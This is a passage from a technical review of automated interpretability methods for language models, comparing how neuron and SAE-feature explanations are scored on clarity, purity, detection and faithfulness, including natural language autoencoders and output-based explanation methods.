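| Worked examples in the prompt | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Cost per 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.70 | $2.13 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | $2.35 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.72 | $3.95 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.73 | $5.09 |

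Clarity improved the most, and five examples were enough to reach 0.60. If clarity and simulation score measure nearly the same thing, as Puri and colleagues suggest, it is odd that more examples should raise one and lower the other. But the score may not be the reason, and Puri and colleagues mention two other possibilities. Transluce explained neurons in Llama, while this FADE test used SAE features from Gemma, and the examples were also different. Scoring one set of explanations with both methods would show whether the advice depends on the score.

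### What Transluce warned about

Choi and colleagues anticipated several of these problems. They warned that a fine-tuned simulator could learn connections between wording and activations that people can't interpret, and would then give high scores to explanations that are less useful to people. They suggested collecting the activations that people predict from an explanation and training the simulator to match them.

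They also acknowledged that their explanations don't describe a neuron's full behaviour, because the test consisted mostly of the strongest activations. This matters in practice. When they looked for the neurons behind a particular behaviour, some of the most influential ones had activations outside the range that the explanations covered.

Their third concern came from early experiments with a tool that lets users search for neurons by explanation and change their activations. To steer a model, users need to know where a neuron is active and in which similar contexts it is not. Choi and colleagues reported "bible" neurons, for example, that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that the field needs a score based on precision.

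A precision score would penalise broad explanations, but it would not detect the errors that FADE found most often. An explanation that mentions only names starting with "Br" can be perfectly precise and still miss most of what activates neuron 5183. The "bible" neurons have the same problem, because they also fire on unrelated texts, which lowers the explanation's recall while its precision can stay high. To detect this, the test also needs texts that activate the neuron less strongly than those at the top of its activation range.

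### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders are a more extreme case of optimising explanations for a single score. They explain a model's entire internal state at one token, rather than one feature across many texts. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the state, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the state from that description.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on three of Anthropic's Claude models. They measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

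$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here *h* is the real state, *ĥ* the reconstruction and *h̄* the average state. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

This measure doesn't require the descriptions to be readable or true. In early experiments, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their FVE increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on Claude's summaries of the texts. During reinforcement learning, they also penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its original style.

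With these safeguards, FVE rose from about 0.3–0.4 after the initial training to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions also became more informative on five tests where researchers knew what information the state should contain, though some gains were small, such as a rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test. The writing got steadily worse, and the share of false claims about the input text stayed about the same. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, so the models don't seem to have relied much on a hidden code.

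The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes training these autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, an older and smaller open model. Claude judged 21% of the verbaliser's claims plausible after the initial training, but only 7.6% after reinforcement learning. Plausibility may have fallen here but not in the Claude models because this experiment used a different model and much less data than Anthropic's.

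The same post tested whether true statements are needed by using initial training summaries that Claude had been asked to fill with false ones. The resulting autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal one, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the summaries' final paragraphs, which describe the end of the text, reached 0.67. A small part of each description may therefore supply most of the information needed for reconstruction.

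Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this is a flaw in the test itself. Their example is a description that says a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and may be all the reconstructor needs. The second half is meant to explain what the state does. If the reconstructor doesn't use the second half, deleting it or replacing it with a false claim leaves the score unchanged. If the reconstructor does use it, the score depends on whether the words bring the reconstruction closer to the real state, whether or not the claim is true.

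Some evidence suggests that reconstruction favours true claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims and found that removing true ones harmed reconstruction more than removing false ones, though the effect was noisy. But as Šekrst and Geld point out, these claims were all about the input text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing. Removing false claims related to the text also did more harm than removing unrelated false ones, which suggests that a false claim can help reconstruction if it is close enough to the text's subject.

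Editing experiments provide better evidence for the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude's state while it was writing a poem. They reconstructed a state from each version and added the difference between the two to Claude's real state. About half the time, Claude changed its rhyme to match. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a connection between the words and the model's behaviour, but they credit the intervention for this evidence, because the reconstruction score alone would not have revealed the connection.

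They propose using the same method to check individual claims. A researcher would edit a claim and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim, which should be marked as unverified. If it changes, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's state and check whether the model behaves as the edited claim predicts.

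Simulation scores have a similar limitation. "Stop after don't, because the model is being cautious" would score the same as "stop after don't" if the simulator ignored the reason. Adding texts on which overly broad or narrow explanations make wrong predictions can improve a simulation test, but more texts would not help with a claim about the model's motives, because it makes no predictions they could test.

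### An experiment to find the cause

To test whether optimisation lowers purity, a researcher would need to vary only the amount of optimisation. An untrained explainer could write 50 candidates for each of 1,000 neurons, using the same prompt format and collection of texts throughout. The researcher would score every candidate on simulation, clarity, responsiveness, purity and detection, using texts not used in the selection, and would test positive and negative activations separately.

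These scores would give the correlations between criteria for candidates of the same neuron, which had to be assumed in the toy model. The researcher could also repeatedly draw 5 or 25 of the 50 candidates and keep the one with the highest simulation score, to see how the selected explanation's scores change as *k* increases. If purity falls as *k* rises, selection is at least partly responsible. If purity is already low at *k* = 1 and stays there, the cause is more likely to be the explainer's examples or prompt.

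The effect of training needs a separate comparison. The researcher could fine-tune one copy of the explainer on the highest-scoring candidates and another on randomly chosen candidates for the same neurons, then compare a single explanation from each. The second copy is needed because fine-tuning can change an explainer's style even when the examples are not selected by score.

A last variation would repeat the selection with a simulation test that includes weaker activations and hard negatives. If purity then stops falling, the problem is Transluce's choice of test texts, and developers could keep optimising for simulation with a better set of texts.

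The experiment would be fairly cheap. Puri and colleagues' cost estimates for a FADE evaluation add up to about 2.8 cents per explanation, so evaluating all 50,000 candidates would cost about $1,400, plus the cost of writing and simulating them.

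## Which trade-offs come from the feature or the wording, not from training?

An explanation of a polysemantic feature can't be clear, complete and short all at once, however its explainer was trained. It can name one meaning, which is clear but incomplete. It can name a vague theme the meanings share, which covers them all but tells the reader little. Or it can list all the meanings, which takes more words.

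Suppose Zhang and Wang's feature, which fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, fires equally often and equally strongly on both. Suppose also that a detection test has 100 texts on which the feature fires and 100 random texts on which it doesn't, and that 10 of the random texts contain some other famous name. A model asked to write texts with famous names mentions Socrates or Los Angeles in one text out of 50.

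| Explanation | Share of texts written from it that activate the feature | Share of activating texts it covers | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Socrates" | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| "famous names" | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| "Socrates or Los Angeles" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Of the two shorter explanations, "famous names" scores higher on detection and "Socrates" scores higher on clarity. The full list beats both and is only four words long. But a feature with ten unrelated, equally common meanings would need ten entries, and naming just one would give a detection score of 0.55.

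### Neurons and SAE features

SAEs should ease this problem, since they are meant to separate meanings that neurons mix. Puri and colleagues compared 1,000 random SAE features with 1,000 random neurons in Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They explained both sets with MaxAct\*, which does not select explanations by score.

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, layer 20 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
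| Neurons, layer 12 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features, layer 20 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features, layer 20 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 |

At layer 20, the features of the smaller SAE have higher responsiveness and purity than the neurons, as we would expect if the features have fewer unrelated meanings. Their clarity is lower, largely because of a cluster of features with low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The explanations in this cluster, like "belt" for "under someone's belt", are close to the concept but too loose for texts generated from them to activate the feature.

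Part of the clarity gap may come from the measure itself. A neuron's activation differs slightly on almost every text, so a near miss may raise it a little, and clarity counts any rise above ordinary sentences in the explanation's favour. An SAE feature is usually exactly zero on a near miss, so the near miss only ties with ordinary sentences. Chance also raises clarity more for neurons, because clarity ignores the sign of the difference. With 15 generated texts, an explanation unrelated to a neuron would have an average clarity of about 0.12, while one unrelated to a rarely active SAE feature would have an average close to 0.

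The neurons' lead in clarity might also not hold at other layers. At layer 12 they scored 0.44, and when Puri and colleagues inspected 50 features from that layer by hand, they found them highly polysemantic. The prompts had been tuned on layer 20, but this can't explain much of the drop, because neurons at layers 3 and 25 scored 0.60 and 0.59 with the same prompts. Since the explaining method was the same at every layer, the low scores at layer 12 probably come from the neurons themselves.

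### Larger dictionaries

Clarity fell from 0.57 to 0.46 when the SAE grew from about 16,000 to about 65,000 features, while purity fell only from 0.69 to 0.66. For Neuronpedia's labels on the same two SAEs, clarity fell from 0.43 to 0.29 and purity from 0.60 to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides concepts more finely, which makes it harder for the explainer to identify and express the exact concept. A single feature for belts might split into separate features for clothing, seat belts and the idiom, and the label "belt" would then be too broad for all three.

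Boggust and colleagues later found the same pattern in SAEs from every layer of the model. With ordinary English explanations, clarity fell from 0.59 to 0.45 between the two sizes, while purity fell only from 0.77 to 0.75 and detection from 0.86 to 0.85.

Paulo and colleagues, however, found that explanations score higher for SAEs with more features. They used fuzzing, detection and embedding, none of which tests an explanation on texts written to match it. The findings are compatible if text that activates a more specific feature is easier to tell apart from random text, but the feature is harder to describe exactly.

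### Which examples the explainer sees

The breadth of an explanation also depends on the texts the explainer works from. Paulo and colleagues tested this on more than 500 features by giving the explainer the strongest activating texts, a random sample of activating texts, or a sample with equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range. The detection and fuzzing tests then drew activating texts from every tenth.

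Explanations based on the texts that activated a feature most strongly were concise and were the best at ruling out texts that didn't activate it, but their accuracy fell faster as the activations got weaker. Random and evenly spread samples gave nearly identical results to each other. Their explanations scored higher on average, but some were too general.

The Socrates feature shows why a wider sample can make an explanation vaguer. An explainer given texts about both Socrates and Los Angeles, and asked for one concise description, might produce "famous names".

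Some other changes improve all three measures. Puri and colleagues increased the number of strongly activating texts from 5 to 50, which raised clarity for SAE features from 0.56 to 0.60, responsiveness from 0.77 to 0.79 and purity from 0.67 to 0.71. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the explainer raised clarity from 0.58 to 0.61 and purity from 0.70 to 0.73. The usual explanations could therefore be somewhat better, and trade-offs account for only part of their shortcomings. But these gains are small, and clarity remains well below purity even with GPT-4o.

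### Replacing English with a pattern language

Boggust and colleagues tried to make explanations shorter and more precise by writing them as semantic regexes, which have three kinds of building block. A symbol matches an exact string, a lexeme matches every form of a word, and a field matches a category, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue". The explainer can put blocks in sequence, offer alternatives, make a block optional or restrict it to a context such as politics. For a feature that fires on times followed by "p.m.", the explainer wrote `[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`.

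They compared the patterns with English explanations of 100 features per layer:

| | GPT-2 small, English | GPT-2 small, pattern | Gemma-2-2b, English | Gemma-2-2b, pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Responsiveness | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Purity | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Detection | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Fuzzing | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.77 |

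Boggust and colleagues describe the patterns as on par with English, which is fair for clarity. But the patterns scored lower than English on every measure of coverage, with the largest gap on purity. They beat an older English format, modelled on OpenAI's, on clarity for all the SAEs tested.

The pattern language may not be the only reason for the lower coverage. The explainer that wrote patterns was given 10 activating texts per feature, while the one that wrote English was given 20. The scorer was also given only a short description of the notation and a few examples, and it sometimes misread a pattern. A more capable scorer should make fewer of these mistakes, yet the purity gap fell only from 0.13 to 0.12 when GPT-4o replaced GPT-4o mini as both explainer and scorer.

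The patterns were clearly shorter and more consistent than the English explanations. The median pattern had 41 characters, compared with 139 for the English explanations. When the explainer received different samples of the same feature's texts, it wrote an identical pattern 33.6% of the time but never an identical English explanation. Patterns cost about $0.20 per 1,000 features, slightly more than the $0.17 for English explanations.

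The notation can express a simple pair of unrelated meanings, such as clothing or the name "Ernest", but for badly mixed features the explainer produced long strings of alternatives that make no sense as a description.

### One explanation for each meaning

Another option is to divide a neuron's behaviour into several meanings and explain each one separately, as *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) does. GPT-4o describes every plausible pattern in the texts that activate the neuron most strongly, then splits this description into single conditions. A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the condition nearest the centre of each group becomes the initial explanation of one meaning. GPT-4o then revises each explanation for up to five rounds, writing eight candidates per round and keeping the one with the highest simulation score.

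The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly more than two in Gemma-2-2b and Qwen3-4B. The neurons were the 200 in each layer that fired most often, so a random sample could give different numbers. Revision raised the simulation score by about 0.05 in Llama, by 0.06 to 0.10 in Gemma and by about 0.10 in Qwen.

Liu and colleagues measured these gains against a version that also split the meanings but didn't revise the explanations, so the gains don't show that splitting helps. Some of the improvement may also be luck, since they seem to have picked and scored the revisions on the same validation texts. When Transluce chose among 25 candidates, this kind of luck added about 0.04 to the score, which is most of the gain in Llama.

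They don't report clarity, purity or recall. They define the target for each explanation as the score on the texts for its own meaning, so even a high average wouldn't show that the whole set of explanations covers the neuron.

The published examples suggest that the meanings can overlap. Transluce's method gave one Llama neuron a single explanation, about American cities that often appear beside the name of a university, including Corvallis, Fort Collins and Rolla. *NeuronScope* gives the same neuron three explanations: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and any town in the world. The last includes the other two and is much broader than the single explanation it was meant to improve on. A reader would still have to work out which of the three to believe.

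Splitting also takes more computation and money. Forty candidates for each of five meanings come to about 200 per neuron, compared with 25 for each direction in Transluce's project. GPT-4o also costs roughly 17 times as much per token as the GPT-4o mini that Boggust and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the extra computation may make the method impractical for whole models.

### Revising against near misses

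Ma and colleagues address vagueness and multiple meanings together. They choose hard negatives by their similarity to the activating sentences, whereas OpenAI's earlier method had GPT-4 invent counterexamples, which might miss cases that GPT-4 did not generate. Ma and colleagues also write the explanation as separate components and improve it through a tree of successive revisions.

Closer counterexamples mainly test precision. A sentence about a bus stop shows that "the word stop" needs a condition, but adding only "after don't" would pass this test as well as adding "after don't or won't". The revision therefore also needs activating texts that contain "won't", or it will replace a broad explanation with a narrow one. With separate components, the revision can add "won't" without replacing "don't", but the explanation gets longer.

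Ma and colleagues report that both the format and the tree of revisions improve explanation quality overall, and that their closer negatives expose biases in earlier methods. An overall gain doesn't show how much of the improvement is in precision and how much is in coverage. Each branch of the tree also needs its own revision and test, so a larger search takes more computation.

### One explanation for many features

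An explanation can be accurate, complete and short without identifying which feature it describes. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that human experts had labelled for an earlier project. The experts used 235 different labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" was used for 101 features across 18 layers.

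McCann measures the ambiguity in bits. If *n_f* is the number of features that have the same label as feature *f*, and there are *N* features in total, the ambiguity left after reading a label is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_f \log_2 n_f$$

This comes to 2.85 bits, out of the 9.50 needed to single out one of the 722 features. On average, a reader who knows the label still has to choose among the equivalent of about seven equally likely features.

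The exact figures are weak evidence about SAE features in general, because most of the common labels concern singular and plural words, so the experts were describing many similar features. McCann expects the problem to be worse for labels written by language models, but has not tested this. The English explanations that Boggust and colleagues collected suggest that exact duplicates would be rare, since their explainer never gave the same explanation twice, even for the same feature. But counting identical labels would miss explanations that mean the same thing in different words.

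One of McCann's two proposed remedies has a related weakness. It divides an explanation's detection score by the number of features with that label, so a score of 0.9 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009 if 100 features shared the label. An explainer could avoid the penalty by varying its wording without adding any information. The remedy would also penalize consistent labeling, which Boggust and colleagues consider an advantage. In their example, two features in different layers that both fire on the token "Advertisement" get the same pattern, which makes the redundancy easy to spot. McCann concedes that some shared labels reflect real redundancy in the model.

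The other remedy, the discrimination score, is more promising. For a feature *f*, it takes the *k* other features that fire on the most similar sets of texts. For each such neighbour *g*, it compares a text *t⁺* on which only *f* fires with a text *t⁻* on which only *g* fires. If *J* is the probability that a language model assigns to *f* firing, given the text and the explanation, the score is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_g \Pr\left[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\right]$$

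The explanation "the word stop" would score about 0.5, the same as guessing, against a neighbouring feature that fires on "bus stop", however well it did on random texts. McCann's pairs also leave out texts on which both features fire. Such texts had been a problem in EleutherAI's similar test.

McCann suggests eight neighbours with four pairs each, and estimates that this would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. The estimate seems to count a detection score as a single judgement. Thirty-two pairs need 64 judgements, fewer than the 200 in Paulo and colleagues' detection test, so McCann's score could take less compute than detection once the activations are available. Nobody has yet published results for the score, so it is unknown whether choosing explanations by it would improve them or how it would affect their coverage.

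### Brevity as a criterion

A score that ignores length doesn't penalize an explainer for adding detail. Paulo and colleagues plan to include length in future scores, and a study by Boggust and colleagues gives some evidence that length matters to readers. The study asked 24 AI experts to write three phrases that would activate a feature and one near miss that would not. It used 12 features for which both the English explanation and the pattern were accurate, so any advantage of one over the other had to come from its form.

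On 9 of the 12 features, the experts separated the activating phrases from the near misses at least as well with the patterns as with the English explanations. Extra detail in the English explanations sometimes misled them. One feature simply fires on variants of "expected to", but its explanation added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future. One participant took this for a requirement and wrote a phrase containing "expected to" as a near miss, but it strongly activated the feature.

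Brevity caused problems for two of the other features. "Days of the week" was an accurate pattern, but many participants wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The longer English explanation mentioned specific events, which led people to write full phrases that worked much better. Boggust and colleagues also describe a pattern for famous musicians such as Taylor Swift that was just "musician", which wrongly suggests that "guitarist" would activate the feature too.

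Short explanations don't have to be ambiguous. McCann argues that short labels must collide because there are too few of them, but three words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form a billion combinations. Most are meaningless, but a small fraction would be enough to give every feature in a large SAE its own label. The experts' labels averaged three words and collided mainly because the experts reused the same general terms for similar features.

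When a feature is polysemantic, each meaning that an explanation leaves out lowers its coverage by that meaning's share of the activating texts. Suppose a feature has four meanings, which account for 60%, 25%, 10% and 5% of its activating texts. If the scorer makes no mistakes, naming only the most common meaning gives a detection score of 0.80, and adding the others in order raises it to 0.93, 0.98 and 1.00. Two meanings might be enough for a reader browsing thousands of features, but someone checking whether the feature ever responds to deception would need all four.

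The experts in McCann's data had a partial solution, an optional notes field beside the short label. They used it for 70 of the 722 features, and more than half the notes contained a qualification such as "mostly" or "except".

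## Does an explanation of what activates a feature also describe what the feature does?

An explanation of what activates a feature does not always describe what the feature does. The explanations discussed so far mostly describe the texts on which a feature fires, but a feature's activation also changes which words the subject model is likely to produce next. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and financial competition but makes words about war more likely. The two are related, because the feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But a reader could not infer this effect from the activating texts alone, and one who knew only the effect would probably expect the feature to fire on texts about battles.

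Some features are much easier to describe by their effects than by what activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words associated with reputation. It activates in the many contexts where such a word might come next, which have no simple description. The explanation of its inputs had a detection score of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The difference between what activates a feature and what the feature does matters most for steering, which means changing a feature's activation to control what the model writes. Someone who turned up the competition feature to get more text about business might get text about war instead.

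### Tests that change the activation

The earliest of these tests, OpenAI's ablation scoring, measures how much GPT-2's output changes when activations simulated from the explanation replace a neuron's real ones. A smaller change gives the explanation a higher score. The test penalises wrong predictions most when they affect the output, but it still tests a description of the inputs that activate the neuron. An explanation such as "fires on full stops" could get a perfect score without describing how the neuron affects the output.

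Intervention scoring, which Paulo and colleagues introduced, tests a description of the effect. The subject model continues a prompt *x* twice, once normally and once with the feature turned up. A second language model then reads each continuation and calculates the probability of the explanation *z*, as the ending of a sentence about what the passage contains more of than usual. If *g* is the normal continuation and *i* the altered one, the score is

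$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log p(z \mid i) - \log p(z \mid g)\big]$$

For example, if the probability of "reputation" is 0.02 after the normal continuation and 0.08 after the altered one, that prompt contributes log(0.08/0.02) = 1.39. The published scores are averages over 30 prompts, with continuations of up to eight tokens.

A strong enough intervention can make any model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe but shows little. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero if the intervention leaves the model's next-token probabilities unchanged and grows as they shift further.

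The explanations for this test are also based on different evidence. The explainer receives ten prompts, each with a list of the tokens whose probability rose most when the feature was turned up, and summarises what the feature promotes. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, these explanations scored higher for SAE features than for the features of an untrained SAE, and higher than randomly assigned explanations.

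Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. This suggests that some features that seem impossible to explain from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. The two scores applied to different explanations of each feature, so the correlation does not mean that a good description of a feature's inputs is a bad description of its effect.

FADE's fourth measure, faithfulness, tests the same explanation as clarity and purity do. The subject model continues 50 ordinary sentences by 30 tokens each, and does so seven times, with the feature's activation multiplied by −50, −10, −1, 0, 1, 10 and 50. GPT-4o mini then judges whether each continuation expresses the explained concept. If *R*₀ is the share that does so when the activation is zero, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the highest share for any multiplier, then

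$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 5 of the 50 continuations express the concept when the activation is zero and 20 do so with the best multiplier, the base rate is 0.1 and the best rate is 0.4, so faithfulness is (0.4 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) = 0.33. A score of 1 means that every continuation expressed the concept with the best multiplier.

The faithfulness measure assumes that a feature promotes the same concept that activates it. The explanation "competition in business" correctly describes when the war feature fires, but it would score low on faithfulness if turning up the feature produced text about war.

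### GPT-2's best-scoring neurons

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested both kinds of claim on OpenAI's explanations. Its observational test used 300 random neurons from those with a simulation score of at least 0.8. To measure precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. To measure recall, the researchers searched a large collection of text for tokens that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether those tokens fit the explanation.

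On average, about a third of the texts that matched an explanation did not activate the neuron (precision 0.64), and half of the texts that activated the neuron did not match the explanation (recall 0.50). One neuron's explanation was "days of the week", but the neuron fired on days of the week only when they followed "on", and it also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Another neuron's explanation said it responded to small or minor changes, but it responded just as much to big ones.

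The study counts any activation above zero as firing, but OpenAI claimed only that these explanations covered most of the neurons' strongest activations. Measuring recall this way is therefore a harsh test of OpenAI's claim, though a fairer test of what a reader would expect from a label such as "days of the week".

The intervention test checks whether neurons carry the explained concept when the model uses it. For example, GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. The researchers record the activations of certain neurons on this prompt, then run "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activations in place of the normal ones. If those neurons carry the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024. The score is the share of 256 such prompt pairs that give the expected answer.

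Since one neuron may have too little influence on its own, the researchers swapped groups of neurons. They chose six concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover 27% of the explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons, and designed two tasks for each. They then compared three ways of choosing which neurons to swap:

| How the neurons were chosen | Effect on the model's answers |
|---|---|
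| At random | Weak unless the group was large |
| By GPT-4's explanations and their scores | About the same as random on most tasks; higher for numbers |
| By how well their activations tracked the concept in the test prompts | Much stronger than either of the others |

Swapping all the neurons in the first layer had a strong effect, so that layer contained the information. The 20% of its neurons that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. But the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

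In the third row of the table, neurons that really did track a concept also tended to carry it. This complicates the usual conclusion that knowing what activates a neuron reveals little about its role. The explanations may have failed partly because they were wrong about which inputs activate the neurons. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the activation-based method chose neurons using the test prompts themselves, while GPT-4's explanations came from other texts.

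An explanation can also fail one of these tasks and still be right about a neuron's inputs. For example, a neuron could fire on every year but take no part in working out the next one. The result is still a strong reason not to use the explanations to choose which neurons to edit, because on most of the tasks this would have worked about as well as choosing at random.

### Explanations written from the output

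If explanations based on activating texts miss a feature's effect, an obvious alternative is to start from the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to do this. VocabProj uses the unembedding, the matrix *W* that a language model applies to its final internal state to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If *v* is the feature's direction, then

$$w = W \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

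gives the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, where LayerNorm is the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer receives the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens and describes what they have in common. TokenChange instead turns up the feature while the model reads 32 random passages, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

Both methods need little computation because they do not search for activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that, for all the neurons of Gemma-2 2B, VocabProj takes about 140 times less computation than the usual method, and TokenChange about 390 times less.

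Each explanation was tested in two ways. In the input test, a language model uses the explanation to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output test, the model that contains the feature writes three sets of texts, one with that feature turned up or down and two with other random features changed in the same way. A judge reads the explanation and picks the set that matches it. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time.

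In the main comparison, explanations based on activating texts usually did better on the input test, and explanations based on outputs did better on the output test. Transluce's explanations had been selected by simulation score, which improved their descriptions of inputs. They did best on the input test but still did worse than the output-based explanations on the output test.

The advantage on the output test was smaller for some SAEs. These are the pass rates for two of them, with margins of error of about two to three points:

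| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama-3.1 8B, input test | Llama-3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2 small, input test | GPT-2 small, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating texts | 56.4% | 49.6% | 44.4% | 44.1% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% | 23.7% | 42.8% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 43.4% |
| Activating texts and TokenChange | 65.8% | 48.9% | 58.8% | 47.2% |

Here the output-based explanations are much worse at describing inputs and barely better, if at all, at describing effects. Even the best of them fails the output test about half the time.

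Combining the two kinds of evidence helped more consistently. On Gemma-2's features, explanations that used all three methods beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. The improvement on the input test is surprising, because the explainer already had the activating texts. One reason may be that many features respond to the same words they promote. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that longer explanations also help by giving the sentence writer more words to try, since a sentence needs only one activating word.

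Outputs can also help find inputs that activate features that never seem to fire. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2 SAEs and ran the model on texts and word combinations based on each feature's output tokens. This activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, but only 9.1% of those in the feed-forward blocks. In most of the successful cases, a single word after the start-of-text marker was enough. Such inputs are hardly ordinary text, so some of these features may still be inactive in normal use.

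### FADE's comparison of methods

Puri and colleagues found a similar trade-off on an SAE with about 16,000 features from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2b. They compared MaxAct\* with Neuronpedia's labels and two simple word lists. The unembedding list contains the ten words that the feature promotes most. The TF-IDF list contains words that are frequent in the feature's 15 strongest activating texts but rare elsewhere.

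| Method | Faithfulness | Clarity | Purity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unembedding | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| MaxAct\* | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| TF-IDF | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The unembedding list has the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity. For example, one feature fires most strongly on the phrase "into trouble" and promotes words about trouble in general. MaxAct\* mentions both "into" and "trouble", which helps a model write activating texts. The unembedding list has "troubles", "difficulties" and "problems", which better matches what the model writes when the feature is turned up.

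The unembedding lists' lead in faithfulness is less certain than it looks in the table. Puri and colleagues measured faithfulness only for explanations with clarity and responsiveness both at least 0.5, and the unembedding lists probably met this condition less often than MaxAct\*. If the averages exclude features that did not qualify, the 0.29 comes from a smaller group of unusually well-explained features. If the averages count the features that did not qualify as zero, the real lead is larger. Elsewhere in the paper, MaxAct\* and Neuronpedia have a faithfulness of 0.17 on the same SAE, with the same averages on the other three measures. This difference of 0.04 is half of the unembedding lists' lead.

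### Why is faithfulness so low?

The explanations are part of the reason. Different explanations of features from the same SAE averaged 0.21 and 0.29 on faithfulness, and a very weak explainer, Llama-3.2-1B, brought the average down to 0.10. But better explanations of the inputs did not help. Using 20 worked examples instead of none improved the other three scores but only moved faithfulness from 0.17 to 0.16. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o as the explainer left it at 0.17. An explainer that sees only activating texts has no direct evidence about the feature's effect, so a more capable one can't do much better.

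The type of feature matters even more. Gemma-2-2b's neurons had average scores of 0.009 at layer 3, 0.011 at layer 20 and 0.025 at layer 25. A single neuron may have little influence, as the experiments on GPT-2 suggest. Scores this low may not reflect any effect. If the model samples its words at random, and a concept appears in 1% of continuations regardless of the activation, taking the best of several multipliers gives an average score of about 0.02 by chance.

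But FADE also steers neurons less forcefully than SAE features. It multiplies a neuron's actual activation at each token, while for an SAE feature it multiplies the highest activation found in the dataset. Suppose a neuron and an SAE feature both have a maximum activation of 5, and the neuron's activation is 0.02 on a typical token. A multiplier of 50 raises the neuron to 1, well below its maximum, and sets the SAE feature to 250. So we can't tell how much of the gap between neurons and SAE features comes from the features themselves.

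At 250, the problem with the SAE feature is instead that the model may produce nonsense. FADE does not check whether the continuations are grammatical or meaningful. If the model keeps repeating "trouble", GPT-4o mini could judge that every continuation expresses the concept, which would give a faithfulness of 1. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting the KL divergence, as intervention scoring does. When they doubled the limit, the results were similar but the text became more degenerate.

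Faithfulness also misses features that suppress a concept. The formula counts only increases, and the rate of a concept that appears in 1% of continuations can fall by at most one percentage point. A negative multiplier might reveal some of these features, if reversing the activation promotes the concept. The score would then be high even though the feature normally suppresses the concept.

### What a successful intervention can show

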